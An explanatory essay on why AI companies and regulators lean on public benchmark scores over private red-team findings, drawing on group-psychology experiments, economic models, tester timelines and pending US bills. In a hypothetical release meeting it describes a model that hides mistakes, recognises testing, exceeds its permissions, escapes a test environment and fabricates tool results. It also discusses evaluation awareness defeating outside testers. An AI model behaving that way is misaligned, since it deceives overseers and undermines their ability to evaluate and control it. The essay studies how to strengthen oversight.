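Three proposals before Congress in December would give the government an explicit power to block dangerous models. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in ways that affect which evidence would count:

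- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. An inconclusive test could then delay a launch, whereas under a power to intervene only after finding a danger, the company could go ahead.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. The regulator would probably have more discretion over what counts as dangerous, and companies would find its decisions harder to predict.
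- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might see warnings that never reached a company's formal report. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. On the night it lost Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. Companies may find it harder to agree on the standard of proof. Anthropic thinks a rule that recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases.

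### Why legal rules use measurable criteria

Regulators mostly use public or countable measures to decide which companies have duties. The EU applies its rules to models above a computing threshold, and no benchmark score exempts a developer from red-teaming such a model or reporting the findings. This suggests that European officials don't regard public scores as the best evidence of safety, since they could have accepted a good score instead. California likewise uses the number of training operations to decide who must report, then asks those companies for a risk assessment.

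The most likely reason is that a legal duty needs a criterion that a company can check in advance and a court can check afterwards. This is an inference from the design of the rules, because regulators have not published a comparison of how much they trust each kind of evidence. The US order supports this inference. Because participation was voluntary, its drafters had less need for a criterion that companies could check themselves, and they chose a secret test. China's system comes closest to letting a score decide a release, but officials there also try the service themselves. Fixed pass rates probably appeal to them partly because many local offices have to judge many services consistently.

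Private findings could become easier to check. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The jailbreak Amazon found would have scored low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same work. A government could adopt such a scale and state in advance which ratings would justify taking a model offline. The government would need its own testers to assign the ratings, because the companies drafting the scale also sell the models.

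## Why do groups give extra weight to information that everyone shares?

Regulators have a practical reason to prefer evidence that anyone can check. A company's executives can use any evidence, but they too may rely more on facts everyone in the room already knows. Psychologists have found that groups often leave out or undervalue facts that only one member knows. Economists have shown that people who want to act like those around them have a reason to rely on information the others also have.

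The experiments behind both explanations mostly used students, and none involved executives deciding whether to release an AI model. Applying the explanations to release decisions is an inference, which relies on information being distributed in a similar way. Every executive has usually seen the benchmark scores, but a red-team finding may have reached only one or two of them.

### Hidden profiles

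In a hidden profile, the facts known to every group member favour one option, but the group's combined facts favour another. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while the other two each had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

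In some four-person groups, every member read all of this information. In the other groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and each person got a different two. In one version, everyone also read all of candidate B's good points but only one of the four bad ones. The members of each group still had all the information between them, and Stasser and Titus warned participants that their colleagues might know things they did not.

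Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 per cent chose A, compared with 18 per cent of the other 38 groups. In the version that favoured B, discussion increased the share of participants who mistakenly preferred B from 61 to 75 per cent.

Stasser and Titus explained this partly by probability. If four people know a fact, any of them can bring it up, but a fact known to one person comes up only if that person mentions it. People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer.

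Suppose three managers must decide whether to release a model or delay it. All three know four reasons to release it: it tops a coding benchmark, tops a science exam, costs less to run than its predecessor and pleased users in an A/B test. They also know one reason to delay, a poor score on a public jailbreak benchmark. Each manager also knows two reasons to delay that the others don't. The safety lead has heard that the model hid a mistake and that it recognises when it is being tested. The security lead knows that it exceeded its permissions and broke out of a test environment. The product lead knows that it made up tool results and gave dangerous health advice.

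Each of the three managers has four reasons to release and three to delay, so if every fact counts equally, all three favour release. Together, they have seven different reasons to delay.

Now suppose that each manager has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning each reason to release that they know and a 20 per cent chance of mentioning each reason to delay. If three people each mention a fact with probability p, the chance that it comes up is 1 − (1 − p)³. A shared reason to release has a 78 per cent chance of coming up, while a private reason to delay has a 20 per cent chance. After the meeting, each manager still has four reasons to release and, on average, 3.8 to delay. More than 80 per cent of the time, a manager will hear at most one new reason to delay, which is too few for the reasons to delay to outnumber the reasons to release.

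In real decisions, some facts matter more than others. If a model breaks out of its test environment, that might justify delaying its release whatever its coding score. The danger of overlooking private findings is greatest when no single one is decisive but several would be together.

Psychologists call the extra influence of widely shared facts the common knowledge effect. It can begin before anyone speaks, because a fact that everybody knows shapes everybody's opinion, and groups often spend their meetings comparing opinions. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a grant panel whose members have different specialities, so they concentrate on what all of them can judge, such as the applicant's track record. Engineers, lawyers and product managers could likewise concentrate on a benchmark score.

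### How large is the effect?

Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the facts, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, a broader meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, covered 72 studies with 4,795 groups and 17,279 people. Teams that shared more information performed better in every setting compared. However, more talkative groups tended to share less of the information that only some members had, according to Jarrett (2009) in *How to improve group decision making*.

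Groups discuss shared facts more than private ones, but the bias is smaller than researchers once expected. Across 45 results from 20 publications, the difference was modest, and it was smaller when groups had few options to choose from or less than 30 minutes to talk. A release committee usually has only a few options, so it might show less of this bias than the early experiments suggest.

Time spent on shared facts may not be harmful in itself. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what they all knew, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. By analogy, a committee could spend an hour on benchmark scores without harm, as long as it also discussed the red-team findings.

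### Why sharing the facts may not be enough

Students may not try very hard to choose an imaginary president, so Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid each participant $1 for every good point of the candidate their group chose, minus 50 cents for every bad one. When groups relied on memory, only 2 of 18 chose the best candidate, which is worse than guessing. When members could bring their written information to the meeting, all 12 groups chose correctly. The same 24 students took part in both conditions and had already practised when they were allowed notes, but practice alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

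Participants remembered only about a third of what they had read. To reduce forgetting, Lightle and colleagues shortened the lists in a second experiment, and recall rose to about 85 per cent. They calculated that groups should then find the best candidate 78 per cent of the time, but the groups did so only 35 per cent of the time.

The researchers attributed most of the shortfall to mistakes. If one member misremembers a fact that all four know, another can correct the error, but nobody can correct an error about a fact that only one person knows. Groups also spend so long on shared facts partly because they are sorting out who remembers them correctly.

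At AI companies, too, colleagues are probably more likely to notice when a manager misquotes a benchmark score than when a manager misdescribes a red-team result, because the manager may be the only person in the room who has read the red-team report. Written reports, such as those that go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, should reduce this problem, but colleagues can't use them to check impressions that nobody wrote down.

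People can make a bad decision even when they have all the information. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, first gave people misleading partial information about job candidates, then gave them the record of a discussion that included every fact. Most still chose the wrong candidate. They had formed a preference from the partial information, and they judged facts that supported it to be better in quality than facts that contradicted it.

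In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) tested individuals without a group discussion. Participants read one list of facts about three applicants for a professorship, stated a preference, and then received two more lists with the remaining facts. Only 25 per cent chose the best applicant, compared with 78 per cent of people who received all three lists at once and had not stated a preference. Among groups of three that had to pool the same facts by talking, only 1 in 15 chose correctly. Each condition had fewer than 20 people or groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 25 and 78 per cent is too large to dismiss.

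The order in which executives see evidence could matter for the same reason. In the review process that OpenAI described in 2025, general performance scores came before safety evaluations. A manager who followed that order might already favour a launch before seeing any safety warnings.

Lightle and colleagues' participants also stated a preference before their meetings, yet every group with written information got the answer right. This is probably because the researchers had assigned each fact a value, so participants couldn't explain away an unwelcome one, whereas Faulmüller and colleagues let people decide for themselves how much each fact mattered. If so, written reports may be enough when a company has agreed in advance how serious each kind of finding is, but not when executives have to judge its seriousness while making the decision.

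Repetition may add to the problem. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to correct for having heard the same argument several times. An executive might see the same record benchmark score in a slide, a draft press release and a colleague's message, and feel that there were three good signs. But Faulmüller and colleagues found little evidence of this effect. People who saw the shared facts on all three lists did almost as well as people who saw each fact once.

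Teams whose members come from different departments may also find it harder to use what they tell each other. *Does information sharing always improve team decision making?* (2016), a study of new product development, found that sharing information helped less when team members had different professional backgrounds. Good decisions depended on whether the team used the information. Most release committees probably include people from different professions.

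### A model of people who want to agree

People can rely too much on public information even if they remember everything and weigh it without bias. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), the economists Morris and Shin showed how this can happen when people also want to agree with one another. Their model resembles John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which each judge tries to guess which face the other judges will choose.

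Suppose many managers each estimate a model's true risk, θ. Everyone sees a public signal y, such as a benchmark score, and each manager i also sees a private signal xᵢ, such as a report from their own team. Each signal equals θ plus a random error. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a more accurate signal has a higher precision. The public signal has precision a, and each private signal has precision b.

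A manager who cared only about being right would average the two signals in proportion to their precision:

Eᵢ(θ) = (ay + bxᵢ) / (a + b)

Here Eᵢ(θ) is manager i's best estimate of the risk, in which the public signal has weight a / (a + b). The managers also want their answers to be close to one another, and r (0 ≤ r < 1) measures how strongly they want this. Each manager's best answer is then (1 − r) times their estimate of the risk, plus r times their estimate of the average answer.

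To find that average, suppose that everyone gives weight k to their private signal and 1 − k to the public one. With many managers, the private errors cancel out, so the average answer is kθ + (1 − k)y. Manager i doesn't know θ and has to use Eᵢ(θ) in its place. The manager's best answer is therefore:

(1 − r)Eᵢ(θ) + r[kEᵢ(θ) + (1 − k)y]

The private signal affects this answer only through Eᵢ(θ), where its weight is b / (a + b). Its total weight is thus (1 − r + rk) × b / (a + b). In equilibrium everyone uses the same weights, so this has to equal k. Solving for k gives b(1 − r) / [a + b(1 − r)], and the public signal gets the remaining weight:

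**weight on the public signal = a / [a + b(1 − r)]**

Let a = 1 and b = 4, so a typical error in the private signal is half as large as one in the public signal. Suppose the benchmark suggests a risk of 2 out of 10 and a manager's private report suggests 7.

| Pull towards agreement (r) | Weight on the public signal | Manager's answer | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 0.20 |
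| 0.5 | 0.33 | 5.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 0.36 |
| No public signal | 0 | 7.0 | 0.25 |

In the model, overweighting means giving the public signal a weight above a / (a + b), which is 0.20 here. At r = 0.8, the public signal gets almost three times that weight. Nobody has made a mistake in reasoning, because each manager correctly expects the others to rely on the benchmark and has a reason to stay close to them. But with these precisions, whenever r is above 0.625, their answers are less accurate than if they had never seen the benchmark.

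Unlike the people in this model, executives can tell each other what they know, and they usually choose between a few options. Nobody has measured r for a release committee. The model probably fits best when people have to give an opinion before they have shared what they know. The pull towards agreement could come from commercial pressure or from reluctance to be the only person who objects.

### How do people behave in experiments?

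Cornand and Heinemann (2010) tested a two-person version of the model with 288 participants in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*. In each round, a computer drew a hidden number, then gave each player a private hint about it and both players a shared one. Every hint was within 10 of the hidden number, so private and shared hints were equally accurate. Players earned more for choosing a number close to the hidden one and, in some versions, close to their partner's choice.

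When only the hidden number mattered, players gave the two hints equal weight. When their partner's choice mattered too, they gave the common hint more weight, as Morris and Shin predicted, but less than the equilibrium weight, which is 0.67 at r = 0.5. Most players seemed to realise that their partner had seen the common hint, but not that their partner would also lean towards it to match them.

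This limited reasoning makes public information less harmful. Cornand and Heinemann (2015) calculated in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* that if people reason only this far, a more precise public signal always makes their choices more accurate on average. It can still do harm if people reason further and the pull towards agreement is strong.

In 2006, the economist Lars Svensson objected that public information in Morris and Shin's model leaves people worse off than having none only when it is less precise than private information. Central bank forecasts, the kind of public information economists had in mind, are usually more accurate than commercial ones. Morris and colleagues replied that public information can do this harm even when it is more precise than private information, if the two are correlated. Svensson's point is less reassuring for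 release decisions, because a general benchmark can easily reveal less about a particular danger than a private test designed to find it.

People can also overweight public information without wanting to agree with anyone. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, gave 108 participants hints of unequal accuracy and asked for their best estimate of a hidden number. When the public hint was less accurate, participants gave it an average weight of 0.36, though the optimal weight was about 0.10. They underweighted it when it was more accurate, giving it 0.72 instead of 0.90.

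The participants noticed which hint was better but did not adjust enough for it. The same mistake could lead executives to trust a poor benchmark too much or a good one too little. Part of the result may come from the study's design, because participants had to choose a figure between the two hints. When the correct weight for a hint is close to zero, careless answers can hardly be too low, so they raise the average.

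### When should a private finding count for less?

Hidden profile experiments cannot show that private facts generally deserve more weight, because the researchers arrange for the private facts to favour the right answer. In a real company, the private finding may be wrong, and a committee that gives it little weight could be reasoning well.

Vague findings can be weak evidence. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault, and testers say a model "feels off" for 80 per cent of faulty models and 40 per cent of sound ones. One such remark should raise the estimated chance of a fault from 10 to 18 per cent. This may be why OpenAI gave so little weight to the GPT-4o testers' unease.

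Repetition should make a difference only if it is independent. If a second tester with the same record examines the model separately and has the same feeling, the chance rises from 18 to 31 per cent, but it stays at 18 if the second tester is only repeating what the first one said. Likewise, a public benchmark score is still one measurement, however many executives have seen it.

A red-team finding may also come from someone who stands to gain from it. A contractor might get more work by reporting something dramatic, and a rival might benefit from a delay. But product teams have an interest in the decision too, and they often choose which scores to present. A committee that discounts the red-team report because of who wrote it should also ask who selected the benchmarks.

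In the Morris–Shin model, all of these reasons lower b, the precision of the private signal. If b is 0.25 and a is still 1, the correct weight on the public signal is 0.80 even when nobody cares about agreement. An outsider who saw the committee follow the benchmark could not tell whether its members were overweighting the score or had correctly judged the private report to be poor.

One way to tell them apart is to change how many people hold a fact without changing the fact itself. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*. They wrote 60 decision problems, each with twelve facts divided among four AI agents. They kept the wording of every fact the same across versions of a problem and changed only which agents had it. A separate call to the same language model then made the decision from notes that showed how many agents held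 each fact.

The deciding model gave extra weight to facts that many agents held, although the researchers had handed those facts out and no agent had checked them. When Imel and colleagues removed or shuffled the labels showing which agents held each fact, accuracy on classic hidden profiles rose by 13 to 24 percentage points. Rational caution cannot explain the extra weight, because the labels contained no evidence about whether a fact was true or important. People may not behave in the same way, but the result matters to any company that uses a language model to summarize staff reports for its executives.

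The same experiments are also evidence against simply favouring private facts. A rule that kept the rarest facts in the notes did no better on average than picking facts at random. It helped when the rare facts were useful and hurt when they were misleading. A release committee that always sided with the lone objector would have the same problem.

### What helps groups use private information?

Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that groups need to discuss and think about information more intensively and with less bias. Remedies that only get people to talk more may not improve the decision. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested this with 281 five-person groups that had to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging everyone to share what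 they knew, and others had a human or a language model (GPT-4o) guide the discussion.

Groups helped by the language model mentioned about three more facts than groups without help, partly because the model called on people who had said nothing, but their choices were no better. Without help, 31 per cent of groups chose the best city, compared with 21 per cent of those that saw the message, 30 per cent of those with a human facilitator and 23 per cent of those with the language model. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

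If the groups had counted the good and bad points they mentioned, about 60 per cent would have chosen the best city, both among groups without help and among those with the language model. Much of the failure therefore came after people had shared the facts. Groups responded more strongly to information about the city that had looked best to each member at the start, which fits Faulmüller and colleagues' finding about early preferences.

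Assigning someone to argue for a particular option looks more promising, though the evidence is mixed. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups with assigned advocates discussed more information than groups that talked freely. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate, who argued against the favoured option, also made better decisions. However, they had more personal conflict, and the benefit may be smaller when the shared facts are more misleading. The study recommends the method only for teams used to constructive criticism.

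Real disagreement may work better than an assigned role. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* reports that people tend to share more private information when their group disagrees, or when they try to recall the relevant facts before a meeting. It also advises telling members about each colleague's expertise. But disagreement between two bad options did not help Stasser and Titus's groups. All seven groups that overcame the misleading information happened to include at least two people who favoured the best candidate from the start. Someone who already leans towards delay may therefore be more useful to a release committee than two people who disagree about the launch date.

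Structure helps too. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups gained most from sharing private information when they followed a highly structured discussion. For a release committee, the experiments suggest a cheap version of this:

- send benchmark results and private findings to every member in the same document
- ask for opinions only after everyone has read it
- grade each finding on a scale agreed before testing
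- have a second tester repeat any serious finding independently

A committee could grade jailbreak findings on the scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies. Each step of the procedure should also help the committee recognise private warnings that deserve little weight, though nobody has tested the whole procedure on a real release decision.

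## How do competition and company structure affect which evidence counts?

A careful procedure for weighing private findings helps only if the findings reach the people who decide while they can still change their plans. That depends partly on when a company brings in its red-teamers, how much time they get and who pays them. It also depends on rivals, because a company that expects to lose customers by waiting has a reason to launch before it finishes testing.

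### Red-teaming as the last step

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. Most worked for technology companies. Eleven described red-teaming that began only after engineers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release.

By that stage, a serious finding is hard to deal with. One tester's team got into a weather prediction system through a back door and paused the sensors linked to it. Managers at first liked the fake disaster reports the team produced, which they thought might work as social media promotion. When they understood the finding, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the engineers defending it had no way to fix it. Another tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted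 that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

Red-teamers also tended to be junior and outnumbered. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who objects to a senior engineer's work shortly before launch probably needs much stronger evidence than a colleague of equal rank would.

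Some organisations tested so narrowly that a bad result was unlikely. One expert's job was to check whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four or five thousand banned terms. A clean result on such a test is very weak evidence about dangers not on the list. An engineer at an e-commerce company said it aimed to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety, because violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single it out. For a company like that, a private finding matters mainly if it could make the company the worst in its industry.

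Ren and colleagues found their participants through social networks and referrals, and more than half had under a year's experience. Most were red-teamers, whose accounts may be unfair to their managers. Many of the products were shopping, education or social media tools. The interviews are good evidence of how a company can lose or suppress a finding, but not of how often this happens, especially at frontier developers in other countries.

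Frontier developers do some of this better. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during training and, for dangerous abilities, counted the highest score any snapshot reached. The company's decision-makers received a separate team's criticism of the results along with the specialists' report. Red-teamers with that kind of access are much harder to ignore than four interns. Launch dates probably put pressure on frontier developers too, since OpenAI's executives cited the release schedule when two employees warned them about poor monitoring.

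### How long do outside testers get?

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and testers have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures could be wrong, but most come with a quotation from a system card or a tester's report.

| Model and launch date | Outside tester | Time before launch |
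|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | External red-teamers | About 10 weeks, inferred from the dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with access four weeks before launch |
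| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. Among the eleven cases, only the outside testers of GPT-4o and GPT-5 had access for that long. In seven cases, outside testers had eight days or less. This does not prove that companies broke the Code, which dates from July 2025. Companies' own staff may also have tested for longer, and many companies never disclosed how long outsiders had.

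The table shows no steady decline in testing time, because some testers had only a week in 2024 and early 2025. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that some testers say they now get far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 2,000 runs, and a tester is limited to 200 runs a day. The tester has a 26 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour within three days and an 86 per cent chance within 20 days. A short test is therefore more likely to miss dangerous behaviour, especially rare behaviour, which a model with millions of users will eventually show.

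Cost also limits which tests exist. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, based on serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

### Why did Apollo give no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6?

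Apollo Research received one snapshot of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo had less testing time than those dates suggest. It decided not to give a formal assessment because, according to the system card as quoted by miclchen, the experiments it needed would have taken a significant amount of time to develop.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated a critical analysis*, attributes the lack of results to evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognised tests too often for Apollo to learn much. The two explanations are compatible, because a tester needs time to invent better tests when a model recognises the usual ones, and Apollo had less than two weeks.

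Apollo's decision left the question of deception open, but Anthropic launched anyway, as it could have after a clean result. The year before, Apollo had clearly advised against deploying a snapshot of Opus 4, and Anthropic had to respond. A company can go ahead much more easily when an outside tester has no opinion. It could avoid this by agreeing in advance that a verdict of "not enough time" delays or at least narrows the launch.

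Anthropic's own tests were also becoming too easy for Opus 4.6. Scores below a certain level would have easily ruled out a dangerous ability to do AI research without human help, but the model had roughly reached that level. Anthropic still ruled out the ability, relying mainly on staff members' impressions and an internal survey, which the LessWrong post says covered 16 people. Apollo would have tested for something else, but without its opinion, Anthropic had one less outside view of a model it was judging largely by the views of its own employees.

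### Testers and the companies they depend on

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to short testing periods and limited access. Testers and companies both know that publishing a harsh report may mean less time with the next model, or none, so companies do not have to threaten anyone.

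Money is a second source of dependence for evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes potential conflicts of interest between evaluators and the companies they assess, with no uniform rules to govern them. Most evaluators are small nonprofits, and there is no agreement on who should fund them, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

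CNBC also reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for what the company called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If he is right, evaluators could lose warnings that never appear in formal reports, whatever OpenAI's reason for the dismissals.

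Critics have also attacked some evaluators' independence, citing their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI risk (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Shared beliefs could bias a tester's interpretation of an ambiguous result, but they are a poor reason to dismiss a result that someone else can reproduce.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside companies with the same access as employees. Testing the final version of a model could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot examine through a connection to the model. Anthropic promised employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the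 same for OpenAI on 12 September, but thezvi judges that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall short of his promise.

Embedding evaluators in a company would give them more time and better evidence. It could also make them more dependent on the company, because an evaluator who has spent months inside loses more if the company ends the arrangement. Fixed terms and outside funding would reduce this dependence.

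### Competing for a place on the leaderboard

While outside testers struggle for time, developers have a strong reason to spend money on their public scores. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model this as a game. Each developer has a model of some underlying quality and can raise its score with extra training aimed at the benchmark. If e is the amount of extra training, the developer's payoff is:

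**payoff = reward for its rank − cost of e**

The game has a Nash equilibrium if the developers can settle on amounts of training such that none of them would gain by changing its own amount alone. Chen and colleagues show that often they cannot:

1. In any equilibrium, the better models rank higher, because a better model needs less extra training to reach a given score.
2. The developer in last place then gains nothing from its extra training, so it stops. The developer above it would stay ahead without any, so it stops too, and so on up to the top. The only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody does any.
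3. If overtaking the next model costs less than the higher place is worth, someone will do it. Then there is no equilibrium at all.

Suppose developer A's model scores 80 and developer B's scores 79. First place is worth 10 more than second, and B can overtake A by spending 1. B does so, A spends more to retake the lead, and both keep raising their spending until B would have to spend more than 10. B then gives up and spends nothing. A no longer has a reason to spend, so it stops too, and the cycle begins again.

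The theorem applies only where a higher rank is worth more than the resources needed to reach it, although the paper's summary presents it as a general result about current benchmarks. This condition is most likely to hold when scores are close together, such as on a saturated benchmark. The proof also assumes that each developer makes a definite choice, so it does not rule out an equilibrium in which developers choose at random.

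A model can overtake another on a benchmark after very little extra training. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models of different sizes extra training for Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns. From the resulting curves, they estimated that 18 training steps, or 144 examples, could change the ranking. They propose that benchmark organisers give every model the same training on the task before scoring it. They estimate that after 3,000 steps of this training, a developer would need at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking, but this figure relies on extending the curves far beyond the training the models had received. Organisers would also need permission to train each model, which companies that keep their weights secret may refuse.

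This game includes no safety test, so it cannot show that companies ignore red-teamers. It does explain how a public score can become less informative but stay commercially valuable, as happened when Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for LMArena voters. Working on a leaderboard score also leaves engineers less time to fix the problems a red team found.

### When does competition bring a release forward?

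In *AI Safety and Competition*, the economists Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model how two companies choose when to launch. Each has a new AI model that may be unsafe, and can either release it now or spend one period testing it privately and then decide. If a company releases an unsafe model, the model causes a catastrophe, and the company pays a penalty and withdraws it. If only one company releases early and its model proves safe, that company keeps more than half of the market after the other enters.

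Suppose that each model has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe and that the penalty is 4.5 times what a safe model without competitors earns in profit in one period. The models are fairly similar, so there is a 72 per cent chance that both are safe and an 8 per cent chance that only a given company's model is safe. The first company to release keeps 70 per cent of the market, and the private test never misses a danger.

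If both companies wait, each can expect half the market in the 72 per cent case and all of it in the 8 per cent case, which comes to 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44. If one releases alone, it earns 0.80 on average in the first period, pays an average penalty of 0.90, and earns 0.72 × 0.70 + 0.08 = 0.58 in the second, for a total of 0.48. The other two results follow in the same way:

| Expected profit for one company | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
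|---|---|---|
| Releases now | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Waits and tests | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Each company does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release, and each gets a payoff of 0.39 instead of the 0.44 it would have gotten if both had waited. They skip a perfect test whose only drawback is the delay. The private evidence has no influence in this example because neither company waits for it, not because anyone distrusts it or overweights a benchmark.

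Such a race depends on the advantage of being first. If the first company to release keeps only 55 per cent of the market, both wait. At 60 per cent, each prefers to wait as long as the other does, but will release if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. A rumour about a competitor's launch date could then matter more than any test result.

If the test is perfect, companies are more likely to race when their technology is similar. If one company's model is safe, the other's probably is too, so both expect to compete for the same customers and have more to gain from an early lead.

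Competition can also delay a release. When private tests are poor and two companies' models are very similar, each company can best learn whether its own model is safe by watching the other release first and take the risk. Both may therefore wait. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry because the companies would earn more in total if at least one of them released early. The public might still prefer the delay if a catastrophe would do great harm.

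This model assumes that companies know the odds and can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage. Neither assumption holds for an open-weight model with an unfamiliar risk. Still, the example suggests that better testing does not necessarily lead to more careful releases, because a company must also be able to afford a delay.

### Does it help to know how good rivals are?

Public benchmarks also affect a race by showing companies how far ahead or behind they are. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modeled how such knowledge affects two states competing to build a dangerous technology. Each state has an ability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is x − s, so caution slows it down. The chance of a disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

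If the states learn each other's abilities and find a large gap, the leader can be careful without losing its lead, and the other state has little to gain from neglecting safety. If the gap is small, both may sacrifice safety to win.

Whether public knowledge makes the race safer or more dangerous than secrecy depends on how much a small lead matters. If even the slightest lead guarantees victory, the leader's safety level falls towards zero as the gap closes, so public knowledge can make the race more dangerous. When luck plays a larger part, a state gains less by cutting corners, and public knowledge makes the race safer. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch happens where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

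The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four.

Unlike rival states, several AI developers can sell their models at once, so a small benchmark lead is rarely decisive, and public scores may reassure some companies that would otherwise assume the worst about their rivals. But a lead could become more decisive if companies use their best models to build the next ones faster, which Choi and colleagues call an intelligence feedback loop. Crowded leaderboards would then be more dangerous, because they would show several companies that they were nearly level.

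### What pushes companies towards caution?

Liability makes a private warning expensive to ignore. In the release example above, raising the penalty from 4.5 to 5.5 times one period's profit would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. Choi and colleagues calculate that a company without competitors would release at the best time for society if its liability were D / (1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is consumers' benefit relative to the company's profit. If consumers gain as much as the company earns, the company would pay for half the harm under this rule. Competing companies may still release too early, because each wants to be first.

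A company can't pay more than it owns, so liability probably works better for moderate harms than for catastrophes. Liability could also discourage testing. If a court would treat a written warning as proof that executives knew about a danger, some executives may prefer not to commission tests that could produce one. A law could counter this by penalising companies that fail to test.

Businesses that distribute AI products can also make safety evidence count. A tester of a virtual make-up and clothing app told Ren and colleagues that early results fell short of what Apple's App Store required for release. The product director was under pressure but could not simply overrule the red team, because Apple controlled access to customers. Banks and other large customers could use their buying power in the same way. Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI told Axios that most people encounter AI through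 companies like these.

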